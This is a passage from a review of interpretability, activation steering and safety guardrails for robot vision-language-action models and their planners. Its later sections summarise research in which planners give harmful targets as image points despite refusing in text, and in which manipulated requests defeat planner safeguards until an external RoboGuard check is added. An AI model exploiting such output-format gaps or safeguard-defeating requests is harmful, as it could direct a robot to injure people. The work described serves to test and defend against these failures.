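Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked more closely at language in the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded moments from ten LIBERO tasks and corrupted each instruction in up to five ways: with a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("left" for "right"), an object not in the scene, or an empty string. They then used patching to measure how much each layer contributed to the change in the predicted movement.

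Reversing a direction in the instruction had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object mattered little, and in GR00T it had almost the same effect as replacing the noun with a synonym. This is a safety concern because a robot that reacts to an impossible request much as it does to a reworded one may pick up something else. But Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts, so it is unknown what the arm would have done. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction asked for something different. Their results show that wording influences the movement, but not whether the model interprets the wording correctly.

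In GR00T, reversing a direction in the model's activations changed the robot's movement a great deal but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. In the mug example, by contrast, a clearly readable signal had little effect. Large differences in activations are therefore a poor guide to what affects the robot's behavior, which is also a problem for alarms that look for unusual activations.

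The study also found that attribution patching, which approximates full activation patching with less compute, was reliable in GR00T but not in π0.5. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T (a correlation of 0.946), but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, no better than chance. For reversed directions in π0.5, attribution patching estimated near-zero effects for several layers where full patching found large ones. A team that used only attribution patching on π0.5 could easily identify the wrong layer as the cause.

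### Features that memorise a demonstration

A sparse autoencoder can show whether a VLA has learned general skills or memorised particular demonstrations. Swann and colleagues trained autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They could name what 95 of 120 randomly chosen features responded to, but most features were tied to particular demonstrations. A memorised feature typically stays active for most of one episode and responds to little else. A general feature switches on briefly at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes.

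Thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers labelled 30 for each dataset and trained a classifier on four statistics: how often a feature switches on, how many episodes it appears in, how strongly it responds, and how long it stays active. For π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, the classifier classified 98.4% of the features in PaliGemma's layer 5 as memorised, leaving 32 general ones out of 2,044. The figure was 94.9% for π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a much more varied collection of recordings from real robots, and 99.5% for OpenVLA.

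Swann and colleagues infer that varied data produces more general features. This is plausible, but they used a separate classifier for each dataset, and the two classifiers apply different standards. For example, if a feature appears in half of the episodes, switches on once in each, stays active for a fifth of the time and peaks at 0.5, the published LIBERO formula gives it a 23% probability of being general, while the DROID formula gives it 53%. Part of the difference between the datasets could therefore come from the classifiers. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) used a different classification on another benchmark, RoboTwin, and also found that most of the features representing the current state in π0.5 were memorised (95.5%). Only 19.6% of the model's action features were memorised, though just 168 action features were active at all.

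To test whether a feature affects behaviour, Swann and colleagues added its direction $v$ to the activations while a simulated robot ran:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They chose a feature that is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. With this feature turned up, the robot approached the object and hovered there without picking it up. With a feature for carrying objects turned up, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it collided with the basket. They tried each feature on three tasks, which is enough to show that the features influence movement but not how reliably. According to Grant and colleagues, the team has also used such features on a real robot to change which object it chose when it had no instruction.

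### Where the tools break down on an action model

Reconstruction error doesn't reliably show whether an autoencoder has kept the information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced each VLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. One version of the autoencoder encoded each position separately, and the other encoded the average of all positions. For π0.5, the averaged version reconstructed its input with at most 5% error, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

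| Model | Success without autoencoder | Each position encoded | Average encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The likely reason is that the 50 positions in the π0.5 expert stand for 50 successive movements. Averaging them blends approaching, grasping and releasing into one vector, which an autoencoder can rebuild accurately without restoring the order. Not all the other models have this problem. Averaging even helped X-VLA, and the collapse in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers wrote the reconstruction back as a correction instead of a full replacement. The original OpenVLA has a different weakness. It outputs movements as tokens, so a small error can select the wrong token, and the errors accumulate from token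 to token. Inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last reduced its success rate to zero.

An action expert also has no vocabulary, so researchers have to work out what its features mean from video. In the vision-language part, they can check which words an activation makes more likely, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues did in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) partly addresses this problem by grouping key moments in the hand's motion and linking features to those events instead of to text. A feature's name is still a guess until someone changes the feature and runs the robot, which is slow. Switching a feature off can also be uninformative. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations,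 depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information.

Results also transfer poorly between models and robots. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that insights from language models do not carry over trivially to VLAs, partly because VLAs combine several kinds of input and output. A single direction in PaliGemma restored the goal in 113 of 150 attempts with π0.5, but the same approach failed in all 150 with SmolVLA. Fine-tuning also changes the activations. Grant and colleagues compared the original OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT and found that layers 1 to 15 were almost identical but the last layer had changed noticeably. Both versions were trained for the same tasks, so a new robot could cause larger changes. A team should therefore refit its probes and autoencoders after each round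 of fine-tuning, because a "grasp" feature may no longer mean the same thing.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models have become less confident in sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. In a large autoencoder for the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features reappeared. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses a practical consequence, which is that a feature switched off in one autoencoder may have no exact counterpart in the next. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis, so a list of features is one of several possible descriptions. A 2025 benchmark cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also found that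 simple baselines outperformed autoencoders at steering language models.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines whether a feature responds every time it should, which also matters for safety. A "knife" feature that activates only for knives but misses a third of them looks convincing to a researcher, who reviews only the examples that activated it.

Swann and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees one concept per feature. They train several autoencoders from different starting points, check that common features reappear, and then test features by steering. They call probes an excellent choice when labels are available and use autoencoders to find properties worth studying further, which is a reasonable way to combine the two. Other researchers are trying to fix the autoencoder method itself. Cui and colleagues, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both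 Concepts and Functions* (2026), propose a reweighted version. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single directions with features of several dimensions, which may better suit quantities such as position.

There is a little evidence from robots on whether methods simpler than autoencoders are enough. In another test without an instruction, Grant and colleagues used a direction built from 32 autoencoder features to restore the goal in π0.5, and the robot succeeded in 64 of 150 attempts. With a direction calculated straight from the activations, without an autoencoder, it succeeded in 74. The autoencoder kept most of the useful signal, but someone who already knew which goal to restore would have done at least as well without it.

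### Diagnosing an ignored instruction

These tools are most useful to developers today for finding out why a VLA ignored an instruction. If the robot keeps picking up the bowl when someone asks for the mug, for example, the developer can run a short series of tests in the same scene.

| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run the robot with an empty prompt | It still picks up the bowl | The scene decides, and the instruction has little influence |
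| Probe the early vision-language layers for the named object | The probe cannot find "mug" | The model doesn't register the word or the phrasing |
| Patch in vision-language activations from a run that reached the mug | The arm now goes to the mug | The action pathway works but received a weak or wrong signal |
| Repeat the patch at several early layers | The arm always goes to the bowl | The action pathway ignores the goal |
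| Move the bowl 10 centimetres | The hand closes on the old spot | The model has memorised a location |

The first and last tests need no access to the model's internals and are worth doing first. The probe needs examples with many wordings and arrangements, or it will learn the shortcut the developer is trying to detect. The patch needs at least one successful run to copy from. Grant and colleagues tested it only where no other instruction competed with the patched goal, so a negative result is hard to interpret. Each test also needs repetition, because if the robot picks up the bowl in 16 of 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

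The right fix depends on why the model fails to follow an instruction. If it doesn't register a word, the planner can rephrase the step. If the scene determines the action regardless of the instruction, the developer needs demonstrations in which the same scene calls for different actions depending on the instruction. More copies of the existing demonstrations probably won't help, since Grant and colleagues found that a tenfold change in their number made no difference to how easily injected activations took control of the robot's behavior. If a VLA carries out tasks it has been told not to do, as π0.5 did, the developer should keep prohibitions out of its instructions and have the planner send it only safe steps.

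## Changing a robot's motion by editing its activations

Once developers know which activations affect a robot's behaviour, they can try to change that behaviour by editing the activations, a method called activation steering. They can turn the edits off at any time, so the method could suit small adjustments, such as making a household robot carry a pan lower or move more slowly while a child is in the kitchen.

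### Value vectors

Häon, Stocking and colleagues set out the first framework for steering VLAs in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They edit the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of any transformer. A feed-forward layer has $m$ neurons. Each neuron $i$ computes an activation $f_i(x)$ from the input $x$ and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers $w_i$, its value vector. The layer's output is the sum:

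$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

The activations change with every camera image, but the value vectors stay the same after training.

To label a value vector, the researchers multiply it by the matrix that the model uses at its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the vector means. In the model they ran on a real robot arm, one vector's top ten tokens include "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer", along with a few unrelated fragments. The researchers then group vectors with similar meanings into clusters such as "slow" or "up", by hand or with an algorithm that compares the top tokens.

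To steer the robot, they fix every activation in a cluster $S$ at a chosen value $\alpha$. This shifts the layer's output by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i.$$

Suppose the cluster has a single "slow" neuron with an activation of 0.2. Fixing it at 6 shifts the output by $5.8\,w$. If each unit of $w$ adds 0.3 to the score of a token for a short movement, that score rises by 1.74, and the odds of choosing the token grow by a factor of about 5.7. This estimate ignores the later layers, which will alter the effect. If the scene had already raised the activation to 9, the same edit would shift the output by $-3w$ and weaken "slow". A fixed activation also stops responding to the scene, so the neuron contributes the same amount whether the robot is next to a child or in an empty room.

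The method needs no labelled data, which is an advantage in robotics. But it needs a vocabulary to label the vectors, so it applies only to the parts of a VLA that have one.

### Whether words survive robot training

Steering with words can work only if a VLA still has neurons that correspond to those words after robot training. To check, Häon and colleagues compared π0 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. They sampled ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers in both models and looked for a pattern shared by at least four of a vector's top 30 tokens. Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma. The researchers estimate that robot training rewired less than 25% of the neurons for action prediction. In the VLAs they examined, tokens that stand for movements appeared among the top tokens in every layer and were most common in the last.

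They also compared π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, before and after fine-tuning on DROID. The movement tokens changed most. Words common in the DROID instructions became only slightly more frequent among the top tokens, by a factor of 1.2.

A "slow" vector could still be left over from web pretraining and have no effect on the arm, so the researchers also tested whether such vectors change how a robot moves.

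### Steering in simulation and on an arm

In simulation, the researchers steered OpenVLA on the ten multi-step tasks of LIBERO-Long, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. They tried clusters of 10 and 20 vectors and fixed the activations at values from 2 to 20. On average, the hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones. This difference varied widely between settings. It reached 148.54% but was slightly negative in at least one setting. An "up" cluster from the later half of the model moved the hand far more than one from the earlier half.

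The hardware tests used π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. The model couldn't do the tasks on this arm without fine-tuning, so the researchers recorded 75 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, 25 each at low, medium and high heights. They also recorded 120 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. The researchers then set six vectors per concept to 10 and made ten runs per condition.

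The arm carried the penguin lower with the "low" vectors active than in any other condition, but the "high" vectors gave roughly the same height as no steering. Similarly, the "slow" vectors reduced the size of the predicted movements, while the "fast" vectors had little effect. The researchers suggest that the unsteered motion may already have been high and fast for this model. Random vectors changed little, which is evidence that the choice of vectors mattered.

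In the speed test, the model predicted a movement under each condition at every step, but the arm executed only the unsteered prediction. This makes the comparison fair, since all the predictions at a given step start from the same observation. However, the arm never moved under "slow" steering, so the test can't show whether a slowed robot would finish the task or stall halfway.

Changing the prompt had less effect than steering, but the prompts were unnatural strings such as "low place penguin in basket". *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) explains that a VLA may not respond to rewording because it ignores language or lacks the required skill. A missing skill probably limits steering too. The UR5 model was trained on demonstrations that included low and slow movements, so steering only had to select among motions it had already learned.

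An independent test had the opposite result. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues tried value vectors on a Mobile ALOHA arm running π0.5. They told the robot to approach some chips and used "red" or "yellow" vectors to influence which ones it chose. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those from random vectors, and naming the colour in the prompt worked better. One possible reason is that π0.5 has a separate action expert, so edits to the vision-language part affect the movements only indirectly, whereas in π0-FAST the same network produces the movements. Colour may also be harder to steer than height, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

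### Side effects on the task

Making a robot move more slowly doesn't make it safer if it then drops the pan. For their main simulation result, Häon and colleagues measured how far the hand moved, but not whether the robot completed its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured both motion and task success for OpenVLA on four sets of LIBERO tasks, fixing activations to try to make the hand move higher or faster. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the four sets.

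| Activations fixed at | Success when steering height | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |

At a steering strength of 20, steering for height lowered the hand's average height in all four task sets. Steering for speed made the arm 13% faster on LIBERO-Long, while its success rate fell from 58% to 1.5%. Some of the extra movement in Häon and colleagues' strongest settings may therefore have come from a robot that was no longer doing the task. In one example from Babu and colleagues, a fixed edit raised a mug so far that it hit the top of the microwave.

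OpenVLA receives a single image and no joint readings at each step, so it can't tell how fast the arm is already moving. This partly supports the researchers' argument that speed is especially difficult to steer because OpenVLA processes each step separately and speed depends on several. But when the step rate is fixed, the displacement OpenVLA outputs for a single step determines the commanded speed.

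Their remedy is to adjust the strength at every step, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the target height or speed and the measured one at step $t$. The steering strength is

$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{s=0}^{t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

where the three constants set how strongly it responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the change in error. The researchers kept $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 20. Success stayed at 71% for height and 72.5% for speed. A second version, which learned its adjustments by trial and reward on each task, did slightly better than the unsteered model.

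Neither version steered the robot much on LIBERO. The arm's average speed stayed within 4% of the unsteered speed in every set of tasks, which is why the robot mostly kept its success rate. The results were more encouraging on a different simulated benchmark, where the learned version raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and success rose from 40% to 48.9%. These experiments only tested speeding the arm up, but a safety developer would usually want to slow it down.

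### Meanings that drift

Editing activations with the same label can also have different effects on different tasks. In Babu and colleagues' tests, fixing the speed-related activations at 20 made the arm faster on LIBERO-Long but 32% slower on LIBERO-Spatial, where the tasks differ in how objects are arranged. Häon and colleagues report that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models, between tasks and over time. They warn that one cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

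The labels are sometimes ambiguous. One vector in the "low" cluster for the UR5 has both "low" and "high" among its top tokens, perhaps because it represents height in general. For "slow", the researchers also included vectors associated with "safe", which may have nothing to do with speed. Developers should therefore measure a promising cluster's effect on the actual robot, over the range of tasks the robot will perform, before relying on the cluster's label.

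### Estimating a feature and correcting it

Buurmeijer and colleagues label recorded runs with the property they want to control, such as how high the robot lifts an object, rather than using word labels. They then fit a linear probe, which they call an observer, that predicts the property as $\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the activation vector averaged over all positions in one layer.

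The developer chooses an acceptable range from $\xi_{\min}$ to $\xi_{\max}$. While the prediction is inside the range, the method changes nothing. If it is too high, the method adds the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

$$u = \big(\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi}\big)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}.$$

If it is too low, $\xi_{\min}$ replaces $\xi_{\max}$. The method adds the same $u$ at every position, so the differences between positions stay the same.

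Suppose the limit on lift is 10 centimetres and the observer predicts 16. If there are only two activations and $W = (3, 4)$, measured in centimetres, then $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is 25 and the correction is $-6 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-0.72, -0.96)$. This lowers the prediction by $3 \times 0.72 + 4 \times 0.96 = 6$ centimetres, to 10. A prediction of 11 would need a sixth of that correction. The calculation adds about 1% to the model's running time.

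The researchers first checked whether observers could read such properties in OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. In every model, the observers predicted the hand's position well, explaining 81 to 100% of its variance. They predicted the upcoming movement less accurately, especially on recordings from real robots. This matters because a safety measure depends on predicting what the robot is about to do.

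They then tested the full method with π0.5. In simulation, the robot had to lift objects either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20 while carrying them. With the method, the robot met these limits far more often than it did without steering, and its rate of task success stayed high. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. When they generated 100 candidate chunks and picked the best, the robot met each limit less than 10% of the time, because π0.5 rarely generated a suitable chunk. With value vectors, it met the upper limit in about 74% of runs but never met the lower one.

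They also steered how the robot grasped an object and which object it chose. They ran the wine bottle test in simulation and the other tests on a real robot arm.

| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Prompt | Value vectors | Observer and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
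| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last two rows are the best evidence so far that steering can improve semantic safety on hardware. Each 100% is 50 successes in 50 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 6%. The robot only had to pick up and move the right object, and the researchers didn't test whether it completed the blender or oven task. The observers were trained on the unsteered runs of the same experiments, so it's unclear how well they would work in another kitchen. The knowledge that metal doesn't belong in a blender came from the people who labelled the runs, so a new hazard would need new labels.

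### Steering the action expert

Both methods above edit PaliGemma, the vision-language part of π0.5. Edits to the action expert, which is closer to the motors, are more powerful and riskier. Jin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in both parts. Switching off a single highly ranked feature in the action expert usually cut the success rate from 96.4% to almost zero, while similar edits in PaliGemma lowered it by less than 5 percentage points.

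Smaller edits can be useful. When one feature was increased by half, the robot lifted 6.1 centimetres higher and succeeded in all 30 attempts. Editing another feature on a different task raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. But one of these two features came from a random sample, not from the ranking designed to find important features. When the researchers gradually weakened features, the success rate fell sharply over a narrow range of strengths. They therefore limited the strengths they tried on the real arm, since a large unexpected motion could have hurt someone nearby.

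Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, steer the expert towards success instead of a named property. For each task they collect up to ten successful and ten failed runs and train linear classifiers to tell them apart from the expert's activations. The classifier's weights $v$ become the steering direction:

$$r' = r + s\,\alpha\,\frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v, \qquad s = \pm 1.$$

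Here $r$ is the activation vector for one movement in the chunk, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit relative to $r$. The researchers tried edits of 3 to 20%. On 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes or object positions, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. They had picked tasks on which π0.5 already succeeded sometimes, so the method makes an existing skill more reliable but probably can't add a new one.

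Lei and colleagues choose the sign $s$ by trial. Although $v$ points towards failure, $s = +1$ may work better than $s = -1$ on some tasks. They suggest that $v$ represents some quantity the task needs in the right amount, and that some tasks start with too much of it and others with too little. They may be right, but nobody knows what quantity the edit changes, so a developer can't predict its effect in a new situation. The method also needs failed runs, which for tasks with a pan of hot oil would have to come from a simulator or a cold pan.

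*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) also pushes a VLA's activations towards those of successful runs. In the runs that still failed, the activations either moved only part of the way or moved and then returned to the pattern of a failed run.

### Steering compared with a speed cap

If the aim is to keep a robot slow near a child, a developer could skip steering and put a speed cap in the low-level controller. Given a commanded velocity $v$ and a limit $v_{\max}$, the controller sends on

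$$v' = v \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{v_{\max}}{\lVert v \rVert}\right).$$

A controller with a speed cap of 0.25 metres per second reduces a command of 1 metre per second to 0.25 in the same direction. The cap applies to every command the VLA outputs, as long as the controller and its sensors work. The "slow" vectors, by contrast, reduced the average size of predicted movements, and an average can fall by a fifth while one movement in a hundred is still dangerously fast.

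Buurmeijer and colleagues' method guarantees only that the observer's prediction will fall within the chosen range. If the observer is wrong, or a later layer counteracts the edit, the arm can still break the limit. They say the method doesn't guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's output. In their lift test, they also tried clipping the commanded motion directly. This performed well, although the lower limit needed a 4-centimetre margin so that the arm would start rising early enough. Clipping is therefore the better choice for a limit on height or speed.

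A cap on speed or force can't control which part of a mug the robot holds. The hand may approach the rim and the handle at the same speed and with the same force, but gripping the rim puts a finger in hot coffee. A speed limit also can't distinguish the fork from the banana. Steering can influence the choice of grasp or object because the VLA's activations contain information about objects and grasps that the controller never receives.

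Sometimes a robot's motion can be changed without editing activations. If the robot should slow down only when it carries something hot, the planner can lower the controller's speed cap for that step. This depends on the planner detecting that the object is hot, but the controller still guarantees that the robot stays under the cap, and the method needs no access to the VLA's internals.

A developer who uses steering should keep the cap, because it also limits how fast the arm can move if an edit goes wrong. The cap won't stop the arm from slowly tipping coffee over someone. Even with steering, the robot grasped the mug with a finger in the coffee in about one run in four, so it should also check its grip on camera before lifting.

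## Writing safety rules and getting the planner to follow them

Steering can change how a robot grips a mug of hot coffee, but the planner decides whether the robot should take the mug to a child. Developers can give the planner safety rules in ordinary language, but following good rules isn't enough if the planner has wrong information about the room.

### From chatbot constitutions to AutoRT

Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI for chatbots in 2022. They had a language model draft an answer, criticise the draft using a principle from the constitution, and rewrite it. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replaced the human judgements that preference training normally needs. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks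 for Semantic Safety* (2025) that people then only have to write the principles, which anyone can inspect.

Google DeepMind's robot constitutions require no training of the planner. The developer puts the rules at the start of the planner's prompt, so they work with any planner and are easy to change, but there is no guarantee that the planner will follow them.

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) wrote an early robot constitution by hand. AutoRT sent robots around four office buildings for seven months to collect training data. A language model proposed the tasks, and one person supervised three to five robots. Some of the constitution's rules adapted science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human. Others discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, and electrical equipment, or described the robot's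 limits, such as having only one arm. The model received the rules when it proposed tasks and again when it reviewed its own proposals.

In 64 ordinary scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The review rejected 17 of those 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators caught the other 14. The researchers also set up five scenes with hazards such as sharp objects and people. Without the rules, 18% of the proposals in these scenes were safe. Adding the rules to the proposal prompt raised this to 70%. When the review used the rules as well, 83% of the accepted tasks were safe. Ahn and colleagues concluded that the robots still needed some human supervision.

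### Rules from photographs and injury reports

A handwritten constitution covers only the hazards its writers think of, so Sermanet and colleagues generate rules from data. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes it. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new image, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. From a picture of a chainsaw on a table, it produced the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because cutting up a table is a reasonable job for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

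The researchers also used 338,265 injury reports from US emergency departments, such as one about a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron. A language model turned reports into test questions about situations with safer and riskier actions. The rules in the published constitutions came only from the images.

The next step is to combine thousands of narrow rules into a constitution. An automated process adds a rule only if it covers something new and doesn't conflict ethically with the rest. A language model then looks for a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats the process. Finally, people review the result, which is necessary because one generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule might suit a hospital, but it would make a household robot nearly useless.

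To test the constitutions, the researchers created the ASIMOV benchmark. Each question gives a model a situation and an instruction, and the score is how often the model agrees with people about whether the instruction is undesirable. The researchers compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best averaged 84.3% across ordinary tests and tests that simulated a compromised model. The table shows only the ordinary tests.

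| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", after one round of amendment | 929 | 88.8% |

Amendment improved the 32 rules considerably. But the 128-rule constitution, which had the best average score, beat having no constitution by only about four points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than whether it broke a rule. Choosing the best of 339 constitutions on the same questions also makes the winner look better than it is. The two-line constitution did at least as well as the one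 with nearly 300,000 characters, which suggests that much of the performance comes from the model's own common sense. Length helped more when the researchers simulated a compromised model, with the long constitution scoring 80.9% and the two-line one 61.3%.

Six generated rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%. That set has only 163 human-labelled instructions, so the gain is about eight more correct answers. The model dates from 2024, and the rules may help a current planner less. The benchmark tests only answers to questions, not whether a robot would act on those answers.

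Written rules can also help a small, fast planner that may lack the common sense of a large one, and people can edit a constitution to suit a workplace. The model can cite the rule it applied, which makes mistakes easier to trace. In a live demonstration, the model flagged someone cutting a banana because of a rule about fragile items, and a developer can quickly fix that rule.

### Turning rules into constraints on a plan

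A planner that refuses a harmful request in text may still comply when asked for another form of output. Many vision-language models can answer with a point or a box on an image, which a robot can use as a target. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested five models on harmful requests adapted from ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the ASIMOV benchmark. On average, the models refused 43.8% of the requests when answering in text but only 12.7% when asked for a location. Safety instructions in the prompt did not close the gap. Fine-tuning one model on a mixture that included refusals in the location format raised its refusal rate for locations from 4.9% to 68.9%, while a version trained only on text refusals had a rate of 3%.

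Developers can avoid relying on the planner's own refusals by checking its plan separately. In RoboGuard, the system from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, a second language model turns general rules into constraints for the current scene. It never receives the user's request, so a misleading request can't influence it directly. Its inputs are the rules, a list of actions the robot can take, and a map of the regions and objects the robot has detected. If the map shows a construction area in region 1, for example, the rule "avoid hazardous areas" can become

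$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_1).$$

This is linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. Other operators express "eventually" and "until", which allows constraints such as "don't approach the table until the pan is on the counter". RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and":

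$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}.$$

Conventional software then converts $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ into a state machine and checks the plan against it one action at a time. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the robot carries it out unchanged. If not, the published algorithm discards the whole plan and returns only the safety constraints, so the robot would need a new plan that satisfies them. The researchers, however, describe the system as following an unsafe plan as closely as safety allows.

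*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already applied temporal logic to language-model planners, but people generally had to list the constraints for such systems by hand. RoboGuard's main addition is to generate them from the scene.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a planner based on GPT-4o, in simulation and on a small wheeled robot. They gave the planner plainly harmful requests and others designed to defeat its safeguards.

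| Harmful requests | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Manipulated, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Plain, real robot | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulated, real robot | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks, but there were only ten in each setting. The real robot received 35 harmful requests, so a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The large reductions also come from tests of deliberate misuse, so they are weak evidence of how RoboGuard would handle a well-meaning person who asks for a hot pan without mentioning the child nearby.

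The researchers proved that the check enforces its constraints whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures came from constraints that the second model failed to write, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning helped the model write constraints. In one set of simulated tests, removing this reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

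### A child missing from the map

Suppose a robot in a kitchen is about to carry a pan and has been given the rule "keep hot things away from children." The rule is correct, but it protects the child only if the robot perceives several things correctly.

| What the robot has to perceive | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The pan is hot | The rule doesn't seem to apply |
| There is a person behind the counter | The map shows an empty kitchen |
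| The person is a child | The robot keeps only the distance it would keep from an adult |
| The child's position | The robot avoids the wrong area |
| The child has moved since the last observation | The robot checks its route against an old position |

If the robot is right about each of these 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

A missed child is especially dangerous because the logical check still succeeds. Let $C$ be the set of children on the map. The rule becomes

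$$\phi_{\text{hot}} = \bigwedge_{c \in C} \mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\text{carrying hot} \wedge \text{near}(c)\big),$$

which means that for every child on the map, the robot must never be near that child while carrying something hot. If $C$ is empty, there is nothing to violate, and every plan passes. The software has then correctly verified a plan that takes the pan straight past the child.

RoboGuard's hardware tests included a harmless version of this situation. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from them. This worked because exploring was safe and the robot detected the person in time, but a robot already carrying a hot pan might not detect someone soon enough.

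A developer can reduce the danger by requiring evidence that the route is clear. The robot would carry hot objects only through areas it had just observed to be empty, so it would have to look behind the counter first. The developer could also have it treat every person as a child, so it would not have to judge who is one. Both changes would make the robot slower, and neither would help if the robot failed to detect a child in full view.

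### Harm with a purpose, and consent

Even with perfect perception, a simple rule against injury can be wrong. For example, it would forbid life-saving chest compressions that break a rib. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot surgeon that strictly follows Asimov's first law and refuses to perform a life-saving operation. Their amendment process replaced the absolute ban with a duty to minimise harm.

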